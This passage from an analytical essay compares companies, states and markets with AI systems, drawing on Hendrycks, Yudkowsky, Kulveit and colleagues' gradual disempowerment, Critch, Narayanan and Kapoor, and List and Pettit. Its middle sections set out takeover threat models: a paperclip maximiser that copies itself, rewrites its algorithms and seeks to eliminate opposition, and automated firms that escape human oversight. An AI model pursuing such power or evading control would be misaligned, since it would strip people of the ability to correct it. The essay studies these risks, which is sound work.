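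But if developers inspect the copies of lax systems and make one in ten of them strict, the second term becomes −0.06/1.1, or about −5.5 points, and the lax share falls to roughly 49 per cent even though lax systems still spread faster. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so meeting them shows that selection is taking place but not whether it is stronger than deliberate correction. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on his premise that selection may dominate. He supports it by arguing that competition will lead companies and governments to cut back on safety and oversight, and he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

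Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, with or without intent. He says that an AI system which automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because this reduces human control. Job loss and reduced human control may well matter, but a system could cause either without seeking power.

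An example from Hendrycks shows that the result of competition depends heavily on what the environment rewards. Microsoft protected Internet Explorer for years by preventing users from removing it, but people eventually left for Google Chrome, which worked better, and Microsoft's next browser used the same underlying technology as Chrome. Selection favoured what users wanted here, but Hendrycks points out that it can equally favour a product that only appears useful. The outcome will therefore depend partly on whether users can tell the difference.

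### What the view predicts

If competition makes organisations seek power, rivals that start out with different aims should all come to pursue expansion. For example, a pacifist government and a warlike one with the same dangerous neighbours should end up with similar armies. Similar behaviour alone isn't enough to support the view, because companies might all adopt careful accounting without seeking power.

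If the view is right, we should also find that, among organisations of similar size with similar rivals, those that pass up a chance to expand later shrink, fail or fall under someone else's control more often than those that take it. To test this fairly, we have to decide what counts as passing up a chance before we know which organisations survived, because afterwards we could make almost any record fit.

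Both effects should be stronger where competition is more intense, which distinguishes this view from the claim that organisations have aims of their own. A monopoly with no challengers, or a state that nobody can invade, risks little by holding back. If competition drove it to expand, it should ease off once it is safe, though perhaps slowly if its habits outlast the danger. An organisation that wanted power for itself would keep expanding, and might do so faster without rivals to stop it.

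## The view that organisations are coalitions of people and a machine would be a different kind of rival

Some writers on AI think that what an organisation does depends greatly on who works there, and not only on competition or company policy, because an organisation can't think faster than its staff or do much that they refuse to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an undated entry on Arbital, a website he helped to found. He accepts that companies can plan, understand their surroundings and deceive people, because the people in them can. But he thinks companies fall well short of a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any person.

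### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Much of Yudkowsky's comparison depends on whether people can split a job into pieces and work on them at the same time. One engineer can design an airliner's landing gear while another works on the wing, so Boeing's best airliner is far better than any of its engineers could design alone. A game of Go can't be split up this way, and Yudkowsky thinks a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than find its strongest player and let her play. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing airliners, and that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

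Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has a simple model of how much numbers help when a job won't divide. Everyone suggests an idea, and the company uses the best one. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The best of n independent ideas then has an average quality of

100 + 20 × e(n)

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so the best idea averages 111, 150 and 165 respectively. The last 900 people add only 15 points. (Miles's own simulation gave lower figures, around 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation closer to 10, but the gains shrink in the same way.)

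Even this overestimates companies, as Miles points out. Colleagues often have the same idea, and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. A committee of human experts would probably have rejected it even if one of them had suggested it.

Extra staff also can't speed up a job beyond a certain point. If a project takes one person 100 days, and 20 of those days are spent on steps that each depend on the one before, no number of colleagues can finish it in less than 20 days. Miles compares a company to a disk sent through the post, which delivers a huge amount of data but nothing for the first few days. He thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies. The introductory site AISafety.info adds that no number of people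 could play great chess at one second per move, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

Yudkowsky and Miles both cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World" team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. The game is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kasparov wasn't on the team and so his win doesn't show that the team was no better than its best member. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, kept a shared record of everyone's analysis, and the voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. The position was still a theoretical draw at that point, and the team lost only because of a mistake on move 54. Kasparov said he had never worked so hard on a game, and he admitted reading the team's discussions.

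Later games had mixed results. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 opponents in 2024. In 2025, 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen, with five coaches advising them. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* reports that they came within 700 votes of giving away a piece on move five. A well-organised crowd can evidently match the best player in the world, which is more than Yudkowsky's example suggests. But a chess program on an ordinary phone can beat Carlsen, and adding people has never brought a crowd close to that level.

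### Why companies hold back

Yudkowsky also argues that companies show little interest in improving how they think. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time and the prices serve as forecasts. He suspects this is because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. A company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, which suggests that investors could see a mistake the company had missed. Even a company that wanted to improve couldn't redesign its employees' brains, and he thinks its attempts at reform would tend to produce more bureaucracy.

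An online essay, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. By that definition, a company improves its own thinking whenever it installs better software, and Hillis's history of the telephone and the computer describes companies doing this for a century. This objection is fair and gets stronger as software does more of the reasoning. But a company still has to wait for people as long as they make its important decisions.

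The same people limit what a company will do. Yudkowsky observes that companies sometimes act as if they wish to survive, and sometimes as if their executives are lazy when facing competition. He grants that tobacco companies have treated the outside world psychopathically, but their employees would still object to a plan that killed everybody, themselves included.

Personal liability can stop them well short of that. In Yudkowsky's example, a company could gain from assassinating a rival's chief executive, but the people who arranged it would take the greatest legal risks and receive only some of the benefit. Suppose the murder is worth £100 million to the company, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the police solve it and a court fines the company £300 million. On average, the company gains £70 million. An executive with 1 per cent of the shares gains £700,000 on average, but faces a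 one-in-ten chance of life in prison. Most executives would refuse, even those with no moral objection.

This check works well for murder, because the police can find the person who ordered it. It works less well when a harm results from hundreds of small decisions by different people. An executive who collects a bonus in good years and repays nothing in bad ones has reason to take more risk than is good even for the company. Heads of state are even harder to deter, since a president who orders a killing abroad is unlikely to be tried for it.

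Staff can also refuse to take part or tell a journalist. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* argued that large companies find it hard to keep a massive conspiracy from leaking, while an AI would have no such trouble coordinating with itself. Even a company that keeps its plans secret still has to deal with governments, customers and other companies, all made up of people who think as fast as its managers.

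Finally, as Hillis noted, companies and states can't function without people, so neither has a reason to get rid of everyone. But a state doesn't need every part of its population, and states have murdered minorities while relying on everyone else to keep the country running.

### What a machine could have

Yudkowsky's machine is a "paperclip maximiser", a standard example of an AI system that wants to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. He lists the advantages that it could have over a company:

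- It could rewrite its own algorithms, and so get much more out of each round of improvement than a company gets from a reorganisation.
- It could think faster. At a hundred times human speed, it would do more than eight years' thinking between two monthly board meetings.
- It could add computing power to a single mind, when a company has to hire more people and have them explain things to one another in words.
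- It could copy itself whenever more computers became available, and Yudkowsky supposes that the copies would cooperate perfectly.

He thinks these abilities could give one machine a decisive lead. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and a rival project is two months behind, it has more than 160 years of thinking time before the rival catches up. The lead would matter much less if progress depended on slow experiments or on building more chips.

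A machine might also start without money or an army and make up for it by inventing new technology, manipulating people, or using tactics that no human has thought of. Companies usually keep their promises to suppliers because they will need those suppliers again. Yudkowsky argues that a machine able to take whatever it wanted from the other side would not have that reason to cooperate.

His last item is that a paperclip maximiser really is motivated to kill everyone who might oppose it. The example assumes this motive, which doesn't follow from the abilities, since a machine could have all of them and a modest goal. The abilities are only possibilities too, and he calls them "potential" differences. They show why a company's record might be a poor guide to a machine's behaviour, but not that anyone will build such a machine.

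### Two ways to misuse the comparison

One of two opposite mistakes Yudkowsky describes is to argue that superintelligent machines would be no more dangerous than companies, so we needn't worry about them. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* comes close to this. It calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but also great good, and expects the arrival of machines to be very different from the nightmare most people imagine. But the companies we learned to live with were slow and full of people, so our experience with them is little guide to how we would fare against a fast rival with no people in it.

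The other mistake is to argue that companies are the real danger without first showing that superintelligent machines are harmless or unlikely. In a BuzzFeed article, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared fears of superintelligent AI to unchecked capitalism and suggested that Silicon Valley had created "a devil in their own image". Scott Alexander's reply on Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), agreed that both might pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value. But he compared Chiang's argument to saying that stars are the real fusion power plants and concluding that nobody will ever build one on Earth. Some of Alexander's readers thought this was unfair, because Chiang was mainly criticising capitalism. If so, his criticism could be right and the machines could still be dangerous.

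In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace takes the usual argument that AI will destroy humanity and replaces the AI systems with corporations. Corporations are also more capable than individuals and pursue goals that differ from humanity's, so by the same reasoning they should take control of the future and ruin it. Hardly anyone believes they will, and Grace concludes that if companies are safe because they consist of humans, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough, then the argument about AI has to include that reason.

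Yudkowsky's list is an answer to that challenge, but it adds conditions to the case for worrying about AI. Besides being highly capable and having the wrong goals, an AI system needs enough speed, unity and independence from people to escape the limits that apply to companies.

### How much do the differences protect us?

Grace's comparison may also be too reassuring about organisations. A reply to her, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, argues that she chose the wrong organisations, because the US and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times. Other governments have seized great power over their own people and caused disasters.

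China's government, for instance, kept to its agricultural policies during the famine that began in 1959, after Mao had dismissed the defence minister who criticised them. Tens of millions of people died. The government was slow, its officials disagreed, and it depended on the peasants who were starving, but none of these limits saved them. Being made up of people therefore seems to make organisations fairly unlikely to cause human extinction, but does little to prevent lesser catastrophes. A machine wouldn't need all of the advantages on Yudkowsky's list to do as much harm as the worst governments.

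His list also assumes that the machine would act as a single agent. Experiments suggest that teams of AI agents have some of the same problems as teams of people. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that one kind of team improved performance by 9.2 per cent at finding things on the web, where its members could explore in parallel. On planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that adding agents helped at first, until the extra work of coordinating them reduced the gains.

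These results count against the idea that copying a machine automatically makes it more capable at everything. They are weaker evidence about a machine that could give a hard problem to one larger model, because the planning tests held the total computing budget fixed. They also measure how well agents work together on an assigned task, so separate evidence would be needed on whether copies would side with one another against people.

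To keep things simple, Miles compares AI systems with companies that don't use AI. Real companies do use it, which makes them more like the AI systems in his comparison. A company that replaces its clerks with AI systems reacts faster and has fewer employees who might refuse an order or leak it.

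## The view that AI will gain power inside institutions rather than against them

Some writers expect AI to gain most of its power inside institutions, as people in companies and governments hand over their work and then their decisions. For example, a company's managers might replace its clerks with AI systems because the software is cheaper, and the company would carry on under the same name with fewer people. If these writers are right, there may never be a contest between people and machines. They disagree about how the process ends. Some think people will slowly lose control of the institutions they live under, while others expect AI to become something like a market or a civil service, which people can govern if they make the effort.

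### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the pessimistic version. They call an economy or a state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems are fairly well aligned at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep them aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't work without human labour and thought.
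3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can turn money into political influence, for instance, and then turn the influence into more money.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps to the point where they can't keep themselves alive.

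The second claim matters most. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want your money, whether or not they care about you, and you probably have money because somebody wants your work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI systems did the work, most people would need some other source of income to influence what the economy produced.

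Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people get richer, but a growing share of economic activity serves AI systems and has nothing to do with what people want. In their severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though economic statistics show rapid growth.

Wages might not fall early enough to warn of either. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise while machines take over some tasks and collapse shortly before machines can do them all. A decade of rising pay would be compatible with both the pessimistic view and its opposite.

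### Why a state might stop needing its people

In Tilly's account, rulers built tax offices because they needed money and soldiers for war. Kulveit and colleagues draw on his later work to argue that the same need made states more responsive, since a government that relies on skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to educate them and give them a say. They think AI could weaken this dependence in three places.

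The first is tax. Suppose a government taxes wages and profits at the same rate, and wages are 60 per cent of national income. If a repressive law drives away a tenth of the workforce, and total wages fall by a tenth while profits stay the same, the treasury loses 6 per cent of its revenue. Once AI has reduced wages to 10 per cent of national income, the same law costs the treasury only 1 per cent of its revenue.

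Governments also depend on police and soldiers. A government can't treat people too badly if it recruits its soldiers from among them, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would reduce the number of people whose refusal mattered. They might also let a government break up a protest before it grew, which would weaken the threat of revolution.

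Finally, people write laws, interpret them and decide how strictly to apply them. If AI systems take over much of this work, officials will have less room for mercy or common sense, like Hillis's clerk who can't override her software. Laws might also become so complicated that citizens could no longer challenge the state without an AI system to explain the rules.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state freed from its people in these ways could end up "optimizing for [its] own persistence and power". They say states have always had some incentive to preserve themselves, but their need for people kept that incentive in check. If so, the restraints states have because they are made up of people would be temporary.

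But a state doesn't acquire aims of its own just because a restraint on it is removed. If a president no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers, the president is the obvious beneficiary. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI systems would appeal to rulers because, if successfully controlled, they don't build rival power bases. The state would serve itself even at the president's expense only if the AI systems running it had that goal, or if competition weeded out states that behaved differently. The paper relies mostly on competition, arguing that countries which keep people in charge of defence and economic planning may fall behind those that don't.

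### What oil states can tell us

No state has yet replaced its taxpayers with AI, so Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens. They argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. They present this as an established pattern, but political scientists disagree about it.

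In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. Low taxes, generous public spending and heavier military spending seemed to explain part of this.

Such comparisons can mislead because oil may not be the cause. A country with a corrupt government might depend on oil because no other industry can survive there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

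Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the longer record mixes two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry, and Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after that. If they are right, oil's effect depends on whether the government collects the money. Timing may also matter, since Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

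The oil evidence gives some support to the worry about taxes, mainly for countries that aren't yet democratic. It could understate the effect of AI, because oil states still need people to work as police officers and judges, and AI might do those jobs. It could also overstate the effect, because a government gets revenue from the oil under its own soil, while the AI systems that replace its country's workers may belong to a company abroad. The government would then lose the tax on wages and gain little in return, which would leave it weaker rather than independent of its citizens.

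The example of oil states also casts doubt on the obvious remedy of having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would keep people fed, but they argue that it would make people dependent on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. A government that paid every household's income could threaten to stop paying.

### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

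The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already described how people might lose control even if no person or machine set out to take it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still ends up at the restaurant. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

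Critch then tells several versions of a story about companies. Software first takes over the work of managers in one version and of engineers in another, but in both, companies that automate less fall behind. Banks may lose their business to automated rivals or automate themselves. Countries with strict rules loosen them when they see business moving elsewhere. Eventually, automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. People enjoy very cheap goods for a while, and by the time they understand what is happening, they depend on these companies too heavily to stop them. The companies go on to use up the farmland, water and air that people need.

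In every version, competition to produce pushes the process toward the same outcome. Critch advises against treating such processes as agents, and his story doesn't require it, since a wheat market can ruin a farmer without having goals. Making one company's AI system more considerate would do little if rivals took over its customers, so people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure on all the companies at once. Critch adds that some of these processes are good. For example, competition between private regulators might help safety rules keep up with technology.

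Scott Alexander imagined a similar economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), starting with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines because this is more profitable. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing but no longer benefits anyone.

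For this to happen, companies would have to be able to trade in a circle. Alexander imagines one company that uses robots to produce steel and another that uses the steel to build robots. Suppose ten robots can produce enough steel for twelve new ones before they wear out. After 25 rounds there would be more than 900 robots, even if nobody outside the two companies wants one.

Alexander himself saw a problem with this. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to people or to companies that did. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed circle, so it would have to form by accident. People would also still own the shares, directly or through other companies. He thought the purpose might get lost along the way if there were enough steps in between. If each of a hundred suppliers passes on 99 per cent of what its customer really wanted, only about 37 per cent is left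 at the end, unless somebody notices and corrects the errors. (He didn't expect this future in any case, because he thought a superintelligent machine would probably emerge from a laboratory first.)

A related objection applies to Critch's story. If every company's AI system faithfully serves its shareholders, it is hard to see why the companies would let those shareholders starve. Looking after people needn't slow a company's growth much, either. If one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 10 per cent a year, while a rival of the same size pays out 1 per cent of its profits to people and grows by 9.9 per cent, the first company will be only about 10 per cent larger after a century. If the rival paid out 20 per cent and grew by 8 per cent, the first would be about six times as large, so the objection works only if people's needs take up a small share of what the economy produces.

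Consulting people could slow a company down, even if employing them costs little. A board that meets once a month can't approve each decision when rivals make decisions every minute. Its members might tell the AI system to stop asking for approval, even if they would prefer that every company, including their own, went back to requiring it. The system would then follow its instructions but still drift away from what the shareholders would have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out. Their case is strongest in industries where the fastest company wins and bad decisions don't become obvious until much later.

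### AI as a social technology

Alison Gopnik, who told Hillis that the goals of organisations needn't conflict with those of individuals, has since made a similar point about AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models shouldn't be thought of mainly as agents. They compare them with markets, bureaucracies and elections, which all reduce a lot of detail to something people can use. A shopper doesn't need to know about a drought in Brazil, because the price of coffee already reflects it. Similarly, a chatbot condenses what huge numbers of people have written. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

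Farrell and colleagues say that such technologies have often misled people and shifted power from one group to another. Societies responded with libel laws, election laws and deposit insurance, but only after long efforts by people inside and outside the institutions concerned. Farrell and colleagues expect AI to need the same kind of effort.

Critch's story works even if they are right that large models aren't agents. He doesn't think competitive pressure is an agent either. Their claim was about models that generate text and images, and they allowed that future AI systems might be more like agents. On the predictive test, a system that carries out a long task by choosing its own steps can count as an agent even if a language model chooses them.

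Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give the better reply in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They object to the idea that officials mainly pass orders down, so that AI could replace them without losing anything. Much of an official's work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. During the Second World War, for example, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. An AI system can produce an answer to such a question, but no agreed score would show whether the answer was good or help the system improve.

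Farrell and Shalizi are also not convinced that AI will strengthen dictators. Chinese leaders already struggle to find out what local officials are doing. If the leaders used AI to write reports on those officials, the officials could fill the files it reads with flattering documents. Surveillance has a similar weakness. A government that wants to predict unrest needs examples of people expressing discontent, but people who fear punishment keep quiet. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that nobody really knows whether powerful AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule.

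This is a fair criticism of the argument about police and armies in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which assumes that the technology will work roughly as governments hope. But a government can give AI a job before AI can do it well. Farrell and Shalizi report that Elon Musk's DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, used language models and AI agents for many kinds of open-ended work, often very badly. They also mention a senior Pentagon official who wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. People would still propose the actions and could still overrule the software, but they might overrule it less often if they had to explain why to a superior.

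### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that people can stay in charge. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean comparable to other transformative technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They expect control to rest mainly with people and organisations, and supervising AI to make up a growing part of people's jobs.

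One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that organisations change slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A tool sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators a reason to keep doctors in charge. Regulators can also act after an accident, as when they introduced new limits on trading after the stock market's "flash crash" in 2010.

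They also argue that when machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move on to work that machines can't yet do. Even if AI could one day do every job that exists now, there might be new jobs by then.

The slowness is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues never predicted one. A change that takes 40 years can have the same outcome as one that takes four. Slowness helps only if people use the time to adapt their institutions, and on the pessimistic view they may be losing influence over those institutions throughout. An online reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, similarly accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

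The disagreement is about whether organisations will always need people for something important. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, in large part for supervision. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI systems will do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them properly. The sepsis example supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but only because the tool was unreliable, so a hospital that trusted it blindly would have done worse than one that didn't. If such tools became more accurate than doctors, a hospital that insisted on a doctor's approval might do worse than one that didn't.

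### What would settle the dispute?

Figures on how many people use AI are a poor measure of its power inside institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the share may well be higher now. But even an up-to-date figure would count an hour spent polishing a letter the same as an hour in which the software chose a company's suppliers.

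Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. These measures are closer to what we want to know, though it is hard to define a decision or to say when an AI system has "mainly" made one. AI companies have the best data, but they also have an interest in how impressive the results look, so someone independent should check the results.

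A high figure wouldn't prove that people had lost control, either. Imagine two airlines whose AI systems set all their fares and routes. At the first, the board orders the system to keep an unprofitable route to a remote island. The flights continue, and the airline loses a little money. At the second, nobody understands the timetable well enough to change it, and the managers warn that any delay would lose them customers to a rival. Both airlines have automated the same decisions, but only the first board is still in control. It would therefore help to track how often people try to overrule AI systems, whether the systems' behaviour changes as a result, and how much overruling them costs.

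The two sides should also expect different patterns over time. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, oversight will weaken fastest where competition is strongest, and companies that keep it will lose business to those that don't, even after AI has caused some expensive accidents. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, accidents will lead to lasting rules, and supervision will remain valuable as the systems improve. The pessimists should also expect governments to pay less attention to their citizens once they rely on revenue from AI. Comparing each government with its own past would test this better than comparing it with other governments, for the same reason that Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time.

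Much of this evidence will take years to collect, and the two sides disagree about what to do until then. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that restrictions based on harms nobody has yet seen need a stronger justification, particularly when it is possible to make society more resilient instead. Kulveit and colleagues think waiting is itself risky, because people who had lost their influence would find it hard to act on the evidence when it came.

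## Can a company, a state or a market have one set of goals?

Hillis and Kuipers think companies have goals of their own, and Mearsheimer treats survival as states' main goal. Both arguments assume that an organisation can hold one set of goals and act on it. This is difficult because a group can contradict itself even when every member is consistent.

### Three directors and a takeover bid

Suppose a company's three directors have to respond to a takeover bid. They agree that they should fight it if independence serves the owners and the company can afford to defend it, but not otherwise. They vote like this:

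| | Independence serves the owners | We can afford to defend it | So we defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director has reasoned correctly, but the board has accepted both reasons for fighting the bid and decided not to fight it. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In a court of three, two judges may find that the contract was valid and two that the defendant broke it, while only one finds both and so holds him liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and point out that it can arise in any group that tries to reason its way to a decision.

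They also proved that a cleverer voting system won't solve it. Suppose we want a procedure that turns the members' views into a view for the group, and we ask it to meet three conditions:

1. *Universal domain*: it works for any combination of views, provided that each member takes a side on every question, doesn't contradict himself and accepts whatever follows from his own views.
2. *Anonymity*: it treats members alike, so the result stays the same if two of them swap opinions.
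3. *Systematicity*: it treats questions alike. The group's answer to each question depends only on how members voted on that question, and the same pattern of votes always produces the same answer.

List and Pettit's theorem covers any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate claims and whether both are true. No procedure that meets the theorem's three conditions can guarantee that the group will take a side on every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept what follows from its own views.

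The directors' votes show why. Two of them think independence serves the owners, two think the company can afford to defend it, and two deny that both of these are true. If the procedure treats directors and questions alike, only the number of votes matters, so the board has to accept all three claims or reject all three. It can't accept them, because they contradict one another. If it rejects them, it has rejected the denial, so it must believe that both of the original claims are true, and yet it has just rejected each of them. (In a group with an even number of members, a tie is enough to cause the same trouble.)

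### What consistency costs

Real groups manage to be fairly consistent by giving up one of the conditions. A board can let its chair decide, and so stop treating its members alike. List and Pettit think many companies do something similar when they rely on the directors to keep the company's commitments consistent, whatever the shareholders think.

The members could also talk until their views are less scattered. If they can line up so that, on every question, the people who say yes are all at one end, majority voting gives the group the opinions of whoever is in the middle. Directors A, B and C can't line up this way.

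A group voting on k questions can also avoid contradictions by accepting a claim only if it gets more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. The board has three questions, so a claim needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three members must vote for it. No claim gets that many votes, so the board ends up with no opinion on any of the questions.

The remaining option is to vote on the reasons and let the decision follow from them. The board then fights the bid, even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the loss. Each of the three workers rejects a different one of these claims, so they all oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each claim,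 so if they vote on the reasons, they will give up a pay rise they all wanted to keep.

This is the best argument that a group can have views of its own. Even if we asked every worker beforehand whether the company should buy the equipment, we would predict the wrong decision unless we also knew the procedure. List and Pettit argue that a group becomes consistent enough to act as an agent only by letting its procedure override its members on some questions.

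This argument has a weakness, because members can predict the result and vote dishonestly to change it. If Director B knows that the board will vote on the reasons, he can pretend to think that independence doesn't serve the owners. That claim then fails by two votes to one, and the board lets the bid succeed, as he wanted. A single dishonest vote can therefore make the decision follow the members' wishes again. Whoever sets the agenda also has power, because a board can be just as consistent if it votes on the decision first and then drops whichever reason doesn't fit.

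The theorem is also about judgements, and a company could keep its judgements perfectly consistent while serving its shareholders faithfully. The theorem shows how a group could come to have a consistent aim that its members don't share, but we can't use it to predict what that aim will be.

### Is a company a kind of artificial intelligence?

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says an agent needs a representation of how things are, a representation of how it would like them to be, and an ability to act on the two together. This definition doesn't require a brain or a computer, so List treats companies and states as a special case of AI, in which the hardware is "social rather than electronic".

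List argues that group agents are real, and not just a figure of speech, because social scientists need them to explain what organisations do. Economists explain companies as maximisers of profit, and during the Cold War strategists analysed the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If we can't explain what an organisation does without treating it as an agent, List thinks we should provisionally accept that it is one, just as physicists accept electromagnetic fields. Its members can quarrel, as long as we still need to treat the organisation as an agent to explain what it does. If we don't need to, it isn't a group agent. List says that villagers who cooperate to provide some public good don't form one, because we can explain what they do by looking at each of them.

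List also describes a difference between companies and AI systems. A company can act only if some of its members act, and their views and actions determine the company's, even if the procedure for combining them is complicated. An AI system's designers only influence it, much as parents influence a child, and once it is running it may need little or no human input. So even if List is right that both are artificial agents, a company's aims can't become independent of people in the way an AI system's could.

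### Markets

A market has no vote that could override anyone. Imagine two traders who can change their situation only if both consent, and suppose three possible situations are worth this much to them:

| | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 5 | 5 |
| S2 | 7 | 4 |
| S3 | 6 | 6 |

The traders will move from S1 to S3 because both gain. They will never move between S2 and either of the others, because one trader would always lose. No single ranking of S1, S2 and S3 can describe the pair as one agent. If we treated each refusal to move as indifference, S2 would be exactly as good as S1 and exactly as good as S3. That would make S1 and S3 equally good, but the pair prefers S3. Where the traders finish also depends on where they start, since a pair that starts at S2 stays there.

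The two traders aren't foolish in the way Omohundro's driver is, because nobody can take their money by leading them through a circle of trades. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, made this point in his essay *Why Subagents?*. He had wanted to find out what the world's financial markets maximise, and in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he said he had discovered that even an ideal market, which no outsider can get money out of, doesn't maximise any one thing.

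In the 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu reached a related conclusion. They showed that even if every consumer is rational, their combined demand can respond to prices in almost any way, as long as it changes continuously with prices, stays the same if all prices double, and keeps the value of what people want to buy equal to the value of what they want to sell. A single rational shopper's demand has to satisfy much stricter rules. One reason is that a price change also moves wealth from some people to others, who may want to buy different things.

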